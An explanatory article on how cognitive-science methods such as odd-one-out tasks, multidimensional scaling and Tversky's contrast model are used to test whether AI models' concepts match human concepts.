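# Using Cognitive Science to Test Whether AI Models' Concepts Match Human Concepts

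## What does it mean for a model's concepts to match human concepts?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and an AI model, agree on which things are alike and which are different. Cognitive scientists have long studied it between people, asking for instance whether a child and an adult, or speakers of two languages, group things in the same way. They cannot observe concepts directly, so they work from simple judgements. In a typical task, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. From thousands of such choices, researchers can work out how people organise the objects. Researchers now give the same tasks to models that process images or text and compare the results with human ones.

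*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. It lists "concept alignment" among the term's many other names. Because of what a concept is, measurements of representational alignment establish less than that name suggests.

### Concepts, activations and lists of numbers

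Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, say that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts and that people rely on them to categorise, infer, remember and learn. Theorists agree on little beyond this. Shea (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Concepts*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is a mental representation that refers to something in the world, such as dogs. The other is the body of information that a person uses to recognise dogs and reason about them, which Shea calls a conception.

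Psychologists have mostly studied conceptions. They first thought conceptions were definitions, but found that few everyday concepts have a satisfactory one. Eleanor Rosch proposed that they are prototypes, or sets of typical properties, which explains why people classify unusual members more slowly and less accurately. Other psychologists proposed stored examples (a metal spoon and a wooden one) or small theories. Theories would explain why children reliably say that a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. Most researchers now accept that people use all of these, depending on the occasion.

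Two people's concepts can match in one sense of "concept" but not the other. Someone who believes that arthritis strikes the muscles still refers to arthritis, a disease of the joints, but has a wrong conception of it. Similarity tests give evidence about conceptions, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model's "dog" refers to dogs. On most philosophical accounts, that depends on how the thinker is connected to the world.

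On the model's side, researchers study activations. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight fixed during training, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes on one number, its activation. Only the activations change from one input to the next. Given a photograph of a dog, one layer of a vision model may produce a list of a thousand activations, and that list is the model's representation of the photograph at that layer. A language model produces such a list at every layer for each word or piece of a word.

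*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain activity in the same terms. Each neuron in a region is one axis of a space, and the pattern of activity that an object evokes is a point in that space. Objects that evoke similar patterns lie close together.

Human judgements come with no such list of numbers to record, so researchers construct an embedding. They assign each object a point in a space, or a list of numbers, chosen to predict the judgements. Machine-learning papers also use "embedding" for a layer's activations, which blurs the useful distinction between a representation that the system has and a researcher's reconstruction.

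### Comparing relations instead of values

The neurons in a patch of visual cortex have no ready-made match to the units in a network's layer. The two systems have different numbers of parts, working on different scales, and even two networks of the same design can encode items differently if training starts from different random weights. To compare the codes number by number, a researcher must first work out which neurons correspond to which units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that this can be difficult and generally takes a separate set of data. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the relations among items instead.

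Take two invented systems, one that encodes each item with two numbers and one that uses three.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Code for dog | 1, 2 | 10, 10, 30 |
| Code for cat | 6, 2 | 15, 20, 40 |
| Code for car | 1, 14 | 34, 22, 6 |
| Distance from dog to cat | 5 | 15 |
| Distance from dog to car | 12 | 36 |
| Distance from cat to car | 13 | 39 |

The distances are ordinary straight-line ones: subtract one code from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The codes have nothing visible in common, and yet every distance in system B is exactly three times the one in system A. In both, dog and cat lie close together and the car lies far from either. The two systems have the same similarity structure, meaning the full pattern of which items are more alike and which less, whatever the code. (Correlating two such tables of distances is the core of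 representational similarity analysis, or RSA, the most common method in the field.)

With three items, a match means little, since almost any sensible system would set the car apart. A hundred items give 4,950 distances, and agreement across all of them is much less likely to happen by chance.

### Same answers, same structure, same concept

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that a model gives the same answers as people, that it has the same similarity structure, and that it uses the same concept.

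Two systems can give the same answers even if their concepts are structured differently. System A above, with distances of 5, 12 and 13, picks the car as the odd one out. So would a system with distances of 5, 6 and 7, in which a dog is almost as similar to a car as to a cat. Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms, which can work quite differently and still return the same list. Inferring a difference from different answers is safer, because two systems that answer differently differ in their representations, in how they turn representations into answers, or in both.

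*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) measured both answers and structure on the same data. In the study, 211 students and four language models (GPT-4 and three much smaller ones) rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, along with altered versions that lacked the key feature. Every model's average ratings correlated significantly with the human averages, but the distances between individual sentences agreed less well. For the small model Llama-3.2, the distances among sarcastic sentences were essentially uncorrelated with the human distances (0.007) under one of the two prompts. GPT-4 came closest to people on both measures. Size had little effect in a comparison of three Gemma models with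 9 to 31 billion parameters.

Some of that gap may arise because averaging over a whole category of sentences smooths out errors that remain in the distances between single sentences. Averaging probably does not explain the whole gap, because when the researchers split the human participants at random into two groups, the groups' structures matched each other more closely than the models' structures matched people's.

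A shared similarity structure does not establish that a model uses a concept as people do. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If every wolf in a test set stood in snow and no dog did, the classifier would label the pictures correctly, and its activations might well separate wolves from dogs much as people would. Testing it on a picture of a wolf on grass would reveal that it relies on the snow. Similarly, Robbins writes in *AI's vision problem* that many classifiers that rely on surface texture would mistake a Sphynx, a hairless cat, for an elephant.

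An old philosophical puzzle, which Rane and colleagues take from W. V. O. Quine, underlies such cases. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and all of these fit whatever the linguist observes. The puzzle applies to people as much as to machines, but people have similar bodies and experiences, so they can reasonably assume that others mean the ordinary thing. Models lack that background, so Rane and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for them. Evidence that a model uses a concept would have to come from test items that separate the concept from features that usually occur with it, or from experiments that alter a pattern inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes.

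### Two ways to probe a model

Behavioural probing infers a model's similarity structure from its answers to prompts, as psychologists do with people. It works on models whose internals are not public, and it lets researchers give people and models the same task. But its results can depend on the wording of the prompt and on how well the model follows instructions. Bollepally and colleagues used only behavioural probing. They recorded no activations, and what they call representations are distances between ratings.

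Activation probing infers the similarity structure from distances between internal activations. It requires access to the model's internals, and researchers must make choices such as which layer to use and which components within it. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that these choices can radically change the result. Probing can also pick up distinctions in the activations that have no effect on what the model does.

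When a model cannot answer questions, researchers can use its activations instead. A vision model that only produces labels cannot be asked which of three photographs is the odd one out, but researchers can compute the distances among its representations of them, find the closest pair, and count the remaining photograph as the model's choice. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, which Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

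### The noise ceiling

People do not always agree, which limits how well anything can predict their choices. Lampinen and Greff report that people reliably pick the cake from a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, but differ over lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. If ten people all chose the cake in the first set and split six, three and one over the second, a predictor that gives one answer per set could match all ten people on the first and at most six on the second. Its best possible score over the two sets, called the noise ceiling, would be 80%.

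With real data, the ceiling on a model's accuracy can only be estimated. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, people compared wood samples in 1,218 triplets, with four responses to each. All four responses agreed for 569 triplets, three of the four agreed for 439, and the remaining 210 split evenly. A predictor that always gave the majority answer (or either answer, in a tie) would match 4,013 of the 4,872 responses, or 82%. This is slightly too high, because each response helps determine the majority used to predict it. Predicting each response from the other three lowers the figure to 74%, because in an evenly split triplet most of the other three always gave the opposite answer. The ceiling lies somewhere between the two. The embedding that the researchers fitted to the judgements predicted 77% of the choices in a test set, which is about as good as the responses allow.

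*Statistical inference on representational geometries* sets out the same two bounds for tables of distances, and cautions that a model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong, even though the available data cannot reject it. Noisier human data lower the ceiling, which makes it easier to reach.

### A common framework

Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers developed these comparisons largely apart. To give them a common language, Sucholutsky and colleagues divide a study into five components: data, systems, measurements, embeddings and an alignment function. In a comparison of students with a language model, the data might be the names of a hundred animals, and the systems are the students and the model. The measurements could be the students' odd-one-out choices and the model's activations at one layer. The embeddings would be the numbers fitted to the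 students' choices and, for the model, the activations as they stand. The alignment function turns the two embeddings into one score, for example by correlating their distances. In symbols, for items s₁ to sₙ:

V = φ(μ(f(s₁), …, f(sₙ)))

W = χ(ν(g(s₁), …, g(sₙ)))

score = δ(V, W)

Here f and g are the two systems, μ and ν are the measurements, φ and χ are the steps that produce the embeddings V and W, and δ is the alignment function. Most readers of such a study want to know about f and g, but the score also depends on everything else in the formula. Replacing the animals with tools, or one layer with another, can change the score even when both systems stay the same.

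Sucholutsky and colleagues also sort studies by purpose. Some measure alignment without changing either system. Others bridge two systems by mapping their representations into a shared space so that researchers can compare items directly, as neuroscientists do with brain scans of different people. A third group tries to increase alignment by changing one of the systems, for instance by training a vision model on human similarity judgements.

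The framework simplifies by assuming that each item has one fixed representation. Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge that brain responses to the same object vary with attention, context and repetition. Shea observes that a person who plans to hunt birds draws on different information from one who wants to keep them as pets.

### Why it matters, and how it differs from value alignment

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, commonly name an internal pattern after the inputs that activate it, such as "dog" or "harm". Anyone who reads the name will assume that the pattern covers everything the human word covers. If the "harm" pattern responds to violence and insults but not to fraud, a monitor built on it will miss fraud while seeming to work. Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, on their account, the system had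 no concept of people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Representational alignment concerns only which things an AI system treats as alike, whereas value alignment concerns whether the system acts according to human principles and aims. A swindler may have the same idea of trust as his victim, and a model could likewise group harmful acts just as people do and still commit them.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argue, in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, that values depend on concepts. They analyse inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and show that a machine that ignores differences in concepts can get people's values systematically wrong. Child psychology provides an example. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching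 someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult may both want equal shares but disagree about whether the shares are equal. An observer who assumes the child has the adult's concept of volume would wrongly conclude that the child does not care about fairness.

Sucholutsky and colleagues, a group that includes Rane, are more cautious about behaviour, saying that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs. The two positions are compatible if the matching outputs come from a limited range of cases. For example, a child and an adult will agree about whether they have the same amount of juice when their glasses are identical, but may disagree when one glass is taller.

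## How do psychologists measure concepts through judgements of similarity?

Psychologists can find out how similar people consider two things by asking them. They can also have people arrange objects on a screen, list the objects' properties, or say how typical each one is of a category. These tasks produce different kinds of data, and the work grows much faster for some than for others as researchers add items.

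### Four ways to collect judgements

In a pairwise rating task, the participant rates the similarity of every pair of items on a scale, one pair at a time. The ratings fill a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item. For n items there are (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 10 items need 45 ratings and 50 items need 1,225. Because the participant judges each pair separately, the task can record judgements that could not all be shown as distances on a single map. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that participants cannot see their earlier ratings, and that what they mean by "6 out of 10" may change over a long session.

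The bigger problem is the number of ratings needed. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings of three sets of 120 photographs, showing animals, fruits and vegetables. Each set had taken 71,400 ratings, or ten for each of its 7,140 pairs, from about 1,200 people. THINGS, a public collection of everyday object concepts used in many recent studies, has 1,854 items and therefore 1,717,731 pairs. If each participant rated 200 pairs, a single rating of every pair would take about 8,600 people, and ten ratings would take about 86,000.

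Kriegeskorte and Mur designed their multi-arrangement method to get more judgements from each action. The participant sees small pictures of all the items around an empty circle and drags them into it with a mouse, placing more similar items closer together. Dropping one picture among thirty others sets thirty distances. The participant then arranges a series of smaller subsets, each time spreading the pictures over the whole circle.

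The subsets are necessary partly because a flat screen cannot show every pattern of differences. If four items all differ equally from one another, for example, no arrangement on the screen makes all six distances equal. In a square, the diagonal pairs are 1.41 times as far apart as the neighbours. But any three of the items can form an equilateral triangle, so arranging them in threes can reveal that the distances are equal. Subsets also reduce crowding. If the full set contains a few faces among many other objects, the faces end up in one corner, so close together that small placement errors hide the differences between them. The software therefore tracks how much evidence it has for each pair and chooses subsets that add evidence where it is weakest. It then rescales the arrangements to match one another and averages the distances for each pair to produce a dissimilarity matrix.

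Kriegeskorte and Mur tested multi-arrangement on only four volunteers, who judged 12 shapes in two sessions a few days apart. The averaged matrices from the two sessions correlated at 0.93, about the same as for pairwise judgements. Multi-arrangement also agreed fairly well with two methods that collect a separate judgement for each pair (0.85 to 0.89), though less well than those two agreed with each other (0.96). The work grows faster than the number of items but more slowly than the number of pairs, and the method also worked on a set of 96 images, which has 4,560 pairs. Sorting items into piles is quicker still, but one person's piles show only whether two items went together, not how alike they are.

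In feature listing, participants see the name of an item and write down its properties, rather than comparing pairs. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave 40 people 70 seconds for each of 12 vehicles. They listed 324 features, ranging from 71 for the airplane to 21 for the sled, and 100 of the features applied to more than one vehicle. Researchers can tabulate how many people mentioned each feature for each item and calculate similarity from the overlaps. When another 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs of vehicles, a simple count of shared and unshared features correlated with their ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when Tversky took into account how many people had mentioned each feature and gave less weight to shared features that many vehicles had.

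The time needed to list features grows only in proportion to the number of items. At 70 seconds each, one person could list features for 1,854 items in 36 hours. Someone must then decide which phrases name the same feature ("has wheels", "runs on wheels"). Tversky also points out that people may mention a feature because it is easy to name or recall, even if it has little effect on how similar things seem to them.

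In a typicality task, participants rate how good an example of a category each item is, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird. This needs only one rating per item, but it doesn't directly measure how similar two items are. A penguin and a vulture might both get low ratings without being much alike. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis connected typicality with feature listing in six experiments. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they tested whether the most typical members of a category share the most features with its other members and the fewest with other categories. The typicality ratings agreed closely with the feature lists.

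### From a table of ratings to a map

A table of 7,140 similarities is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns it into a map on which similar items lie close together. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed a version in the early 1960s that needs only the order of the similarities, which is useful because a rating of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much similarity as a rating of 4.

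The program starts with the items at provisional positions and measures the distances between them. It then compares the order of these distances with the order of the judgements: the pair that people found least alike should be farthest apart, and so on down to the most similar pair. It shifts the points to reduce the mismatches and repeats this until no small shift helps. A common measure of the remaining error is called stress:

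stress = √( Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² )

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map, and the values d̂ᵢⱼ are as close to these distances as possible while keeping all the pairs in the right order. Zero stress means the order is perfect. By convention, a value above 0.2 means a poor fit. Extra dimensions make it easier to fit the data, so researchers look for the smallest number that gives a good enough fit. Marjieh and colleagues chose four dimensions.

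Knowing only the order of the distances can be enough to determine the distances. For example, 120 items in four dimensions have only 480 coordinates, but these must put 7,140 distances in the right order, so the points have little room to move.

Researchers have to interpret the map from where the items lie, because the program does not name the axes and rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. In two-dimensional maps of the photographs, the animals formed groups such as birds, reptiles, herbivores and carnivores. The fruits and vegetables spread out more evenly, largely by colour.

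### Shepard's law of generalisation

Someone who has been ill after eating one mushroom must decide whether to avoid another that looks a little different. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Shepard proposed that the probability of extending what one has learned from one item to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

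g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how steeply the curve falls. Each further step of the same length reduces the probability by the same proportion, so if one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter. Shepard found this pattern in people for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, and in pigeons for colours.

Shepard also gave a reason to expect this pattern. The harmful mushrooms occupy some region of the psychological space, and the person knows one point in that region but not its size or position. In a one-dimensional space, if the region is L units long and equally likely to lie in any position that includes the known point, the chance that it also includes a second point d units away is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. If the person considers lengths of 2, 4 and 8 equally likely, the average chance is 0.42 at a distance of 2, 0.17 at 4 and 0.08 at 6. The curve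 drops steeply and then flattens because even a small region can include a nearby point, but only a large one can include a distant point. Shepard showed that many different assumptions about the sizes lead to something close to an exponential curve.

Shepard's universal law of generalization is hard to test because researchers can only infer psychological distance indirectly, and even for pure tones it is controversial whether an inner space exists at all (Chater and Vitányi, 2003, *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*). Shepard's scaling method assumes that the space exists and that similarity falls with distance. It avoids one kind of circularity because it doesn't assume that the fall is exponential.

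Most tests have used small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues used the photographs, and they also asked 2,406 people a question closer to Shepard's own: if the animal in one picture has a certain (fictitious) enzyme, how likely is the animal in the other to have it? Exponential curves fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise. The similarity ratings correlated less strongly with the answers about enzymes, at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise accounts for part of that gap, but people may also have considered different properties when answering the two questions.

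### Tversky's challenge

A map represents dissimilarity as distance, and distances obey three rules. The distance from a point to itself is always zero, and no two points are closer than that (minimality). The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a (symmetry). Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). Tversky argued that judgements of similarity do not reliably follow any of these rules.

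His evidence against minimality comes from experiments in which people must recognise or identify items. People recognise some items as identical to themselves more often than others, and they sometimes identify an item as another one more often than as itself. If their answers depended only on distance, they would recognise every item as identical to itself equally often.

Tversky's evidence against symmetry is more extensive. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other, and asked which order they preferred when comparing the two. For one pair, 66 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated how similar one country was to the other, and each pair was presented to one group in the opposite order from the other. On average, students gave higher ratings when the less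 prominent country came first.

People's judgements of similarity could be asymmetric because of a bias towards certain responses, even if similarity itself is symmetric, as distance is. To rule this out, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two letters one after the other and asked only whether they were the same. Participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter and more, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when the roles were reversed.

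Tversky offered an example against the triangle inequality, based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He did not regard this as a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 3 would break the rule, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it.

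Other results are hard to explain with any single map, even one that breaks these rules. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%. In another experiment, 67% of one group judged West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of a different group judged the two Germanys more different than Ceylon and Nepal.

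### The contrast model

Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features instead of positions in a space. If A is the set of features of item a, and B that of item b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that items a and b share, A − B contains those that only a has, and B − A contains those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β determine how much each set counts.

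Take two invented sets of features:

- **Tangerine:** citrus, orange-coloured, segmented, easy to peel
- **Orange:** citrus, orange-coloured, segmented, made into juice, made into marmalade, shares its name with a colour

The tangerine and the orange share three features. The tangerine has one of its own and the orange has three. In this example, every feature counts as 1, θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Tversky expected α to exceed β because people who are asked how similar a is to b focus on a.

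S(tangerine, orange) = 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.6

S(orange, tangerine) = 3 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

The tangerine is more similar to the orange than the orange is to the tangerine, because the three features that only the orange has count heavily only when the orange comes first. If someone asks how similar the two are to each other, neither has priority, so α and β can both be set to 0.5, which gives a similarity of 1 in either direction.

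The model can also explain the other results. Shared features weigh more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference, so two countries the students knew well, such as the two Germanys, could be judged both more similar and more different than a less familiar pair. To explain the Austria result, Tversky suggested that features become more prominent when they help divide the set into groups. When the set included Poland, the students tended to pair Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. When it included Norway instead, they tended to pair Norway with Sweden and Austria with Hungary.

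This flexibility makes the model harder to refute, because a researcher must first decide what the features are. Tversky acknowledged that any test of his axioms is also a test of that decision. Shanon (1988), in *On the similarity of features*, objected that people identify features by judging similarity. For example, people can say that a tangerine and an orange are both orange-coloured only if they already find the two shades sufficiently alike.

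### How a spatial model can survive

Supporters of spatial models can let the importance of each dimension change from one comparison to another. Kriegeskorte and Mur give this reply, drawing on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of concepts as regions in a space. With a weight wₖ for each dimension k, the distance becomes

d(x, y) = √( Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² )

In an invented example, Jamaica is at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10) on two dimensions, geography and politics. Someone who compares Jamaica with Cuba may think only of geography, which makes the distance 1. Someone who compares Cuba with Russia may think only of politics, which again makes the distance 1. Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart on both dimensions, so their distance is 10 for any weights on the dimensions that add up to 1. The three judgements break the triangle inequality, because 10 is more than 1 + 1, although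 each judgement comes from an ordinary space. Asymmetry can arise in the same way if the item mentioned first affects the weights.

Tversky's results therefore rule out one fixed space for all comparisons, but not a space whose weights shift. The shifting weights play much the same role as the changing prominence of features in his model, and both equally need an independent explanation. Kriegeskorte and Mur prefer the spatial model partly because it naturally handles properties that vary continuously, such as size. In *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, Decock and Douven reject the philosophical argument that Tversky's account is preferable because it explains similarity in terms of the identity of features, which is less puzzling.

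The two approaches are also mathematically related. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) generalises Shepard's argument about unknown regions so that it no longer requires a continuous space. A version of Tversky's model is a special case of this generalised argument.

Many researchers remove asymmetries from their data. Tversky himself considered symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. Marjieh and colleagues combined the two directions of each enzyme question into a single value before they fitted their maps, so their results supporting Shepard's law do not show whether the original judgements were symmetric.

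### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack", had a more radical objection that applies to both features and spaces. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. A tangerine and a lorry, for example, both weigh more than a gram and both exist on Earth. Calling two things similar is therefore uninformative until we specify in what respect, and then we no longer need the word "similar". In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice its shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about where it is going and who owns it.

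One answer is that people's ratings agree fairly well and that the maps derived from them predict other behaviour, such as how people categorise things. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, consider this answer but doubt it would persuade a critic. Experimenters and participants may share assumptions about which properties matter, and experimenters may choose situations where those assumptions hold.

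They accept that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but deny that these respects are arbitrary. Context fixes some of them in predictable ways. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than with no context. If an experimenter shows young children an object and asks them to "find another one", the children may go by size or texture, but if the experimenter calls the object a "wug" and asks for another wug, they rely more on shape.

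Comparing two things also determines some of the respects in which people judge them similar. Medin and colleagues argue that people match the parts of the two things, and that this affects which properties come to mind. Someone comparing the United States with England may think of English football, and only then recall that the United States has played in the World Cup. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, use the same idea to distinguish two kinds of difference. People notice the first kind by matching parts, as when they match wheels with wheels and find that a car has four and a motorcycle two. The second kind involves a part with no counterpart, such as a car's seat belts, which most motorcycles lack.

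Medin and colleagues also think that Goodman overlooked the purpose of judging overall similarity. If two snakes are alike in many respects, a person who knows that one is venomous has reason to be wary of the other. Knowing only that they are the same length would support few such inferences. Naming a single respect does not explain how people combine many properties into one judgement.

Similarity can therefore still be studied, but only as a product of particular comparisons. A similarity matrix records how certain people compared certain items in answer to a certain question. Adding items, or asking about enzymes instead of how alike the items are, can change the matrix even when what those people know stays the same.

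Researchers can give a language model the pairwise rating, feature listing and typicality rating tasks unchanged, because the questions are in words and the answers are in words or numbers. A model that accepts images can also rate photographs and do the odd-one-out task with them. In multi-arrangement, participants move pictures around on a screen, so a text-only model would need a different version, such as one that asks for coordinates. A vision model that produces only labels can't do any of these tasks, so researchers have to use its activations instead.

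## How does the odd-one-out task reveal the dimensions of concepts?

Picking the odd one out of three objects means choosing the most similar of three pairs. The task uses no rating scale, so it doesn't matter that one person's "6 out of 10" is another's 8. It also partly answers Goodman's question about similarity, "similar in what respect?", because the third object suggests a respect in which to compare the other two.

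### How a third item supplies a context

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does. If the other two items are a lipstick and a rock, they could pair the tomato with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw both.

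Any one trial therefore says little about how similar two objects are in general. To get a general measure, researchers vary the third item and average:

similarity(i, j) = average over all k of P(i and j are paired | i, j, k)

Here i and j are the two objects, k is the third, and P is the probability that people pair i with j. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and its average over all pairs is exactly one third because each trial picks one of three possible pairs. The similarity of two objects depends on what else is in the collection. Adding fifty breeds of dog would lower the similarity of a dog and a cat, because the third object would more often be a closer match for the dog. Researchers can also use this dependence deliberately, for example by averaging only over animals to get a finer measure of how animals differ from one another.

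### The THINGS judgements

The largest set of such judgements uses THINGS, the collection of 1,854 object concepts. These concepts form 1,060,412,604 possible triplets, far too many to test them all. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,517,400 choices from 14,025 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers showed workers one unlabelled photograph of each object and did not tell them what should count as odd. Workers earned ten cents for 20 trials and typically took just under three seconds per trial.

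Some people answer such tasks carelessly, so the researchers excluded workers for any of three reasons:

- **Speed:** in at least five sets of 20 trials, more than a quarter of the answers took less than 0.8 seconds and more than half took less than 1.1 seconds.
- **Repetition:** over 200 or more trials, the pattern of answers was unusually repetitive, falling outside the range that covered 95% of workers.
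- **Inconsistency:** the worker reported more than three different ages.

These rules removed 15% of the choices, leaving 4,699,160 from 12,340 people. Those choices cover only 0.44% of the possible triplets but a much larger share of the possible pairs. In the data for fitting and testing the model, each pair of objects appeared about eight times on average, and 98% of pairs appeared at least six times.

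To estimate the noise ceiling, Hebart and colleagues showed some triplets to many people and averaged the share who gave the most common answer. Two sets of 1,000 triplets gave ceilings of 68.7% and 67.7%, and other estimates are about 67%. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When the same person saw a triplet twice, the ceiling rose to 86.3%. This is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people, which an embedding fitted to everyone's pooled choices cannot capture.

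The sample has other limits. The workers were in the United States, and the objects have names in American English. More women than men took part (6,619 against 4,400), and 5,170 people gave no age. A chef might well group foods differently. The judgements also concern particular photographs, although people seem to answer in much the same way when they see words instead. In *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, 1.3 million judgements of 1,388 nouns produced similarities that correlated at 0.83 with those from the pictures.

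### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues devised SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) to find, for each object, a short list of numbers that would predict people's choices. Each number measures how strongly one dimension applies to the object, and none may be negative. SPoSE calculates the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their lists, multiplying the two values on each dimension and adding up the results.

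Sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢf xⱼf, summed over the dimensions f

A function called softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

P(i and j are paired) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are just two dimensions, "animal-related" and "vehicle-related", and a dog has the values (2, 0), a cat (1.5, 0.2) and a car (0, 2).

| Pair | Dot product | Exponential | Probability of this pair | Odd one out |
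|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.89 | Car |
| Cat and car | 1.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.07 | Dog |
| Dog and car | 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | Cat |

If a wolf at (2.2, 0) replaces the car, the dot product is 4.4 for dog and wolf and 3.3 for cat and wolf. The probability that people pair the dog with the cat falls from 0.89 to 0.16, although the values for the dog and the cat stay the same. The similarity of dog and cat, averaged over the car and the wolf as third items, is 0.52.

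The size of the values matters too. Doubling all of them in the first example would quadruple the dot products and make the car the odd one out almost every time. Large values therefore describe choices on which people nearly always agree, and small ones describe choices on which they often disagree.

Zheng and colleagues see SPoSE as a blend of the two traditional accounts of similarity. Most values are close to zero, so when only two of the objects belong to the same category, the choice depends mainly on how many dimensions they share, much as in a feature model. When all three belong to the same category, they share most of their dimensions, and the choice depends on the exact values, as in a spatial model. (Zheng and colleagues also tried ordinary distances in place of dot products, which predicted slightly worse.)

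But SPoSE allows for context in only one way. Adding a wolf can make the model less likely to pair the dog with the cat, because the dog could be paired with the wolf instead, but it doesn't change how similar the dog and the cat are. In Tversky's experiment, people preferred Sweden to Hungary as the country most similar to Austria when the third option was Poland, but replacing Poland with Norway reversed that preference. Fixed similarities and a softmax cannot produce this reversal, because the ratio between the probabilities of choosing Sweden and Hungary would stay the same whatever the third country was.

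### Why the values are sparse and non-negative

Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. The program gives each object 90 random values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a total cost:

cost = −Σ ln P(the pair that the person chose) + λ Σ xᵢf

The first sum runs over all the trials. The trial with the car adds 0.12 if the person picks the car as the odd one out, but 3.1 if the person picks the cat. The second sum is the sparsity penalty. It adds an amount proportional to the size of each value, so a value stays above zero only if it lowers the first sum by more than it raises the penalty. Researchers test different rates λ for the penalty and use the one that gives the best predictions of choices the program has not seen.

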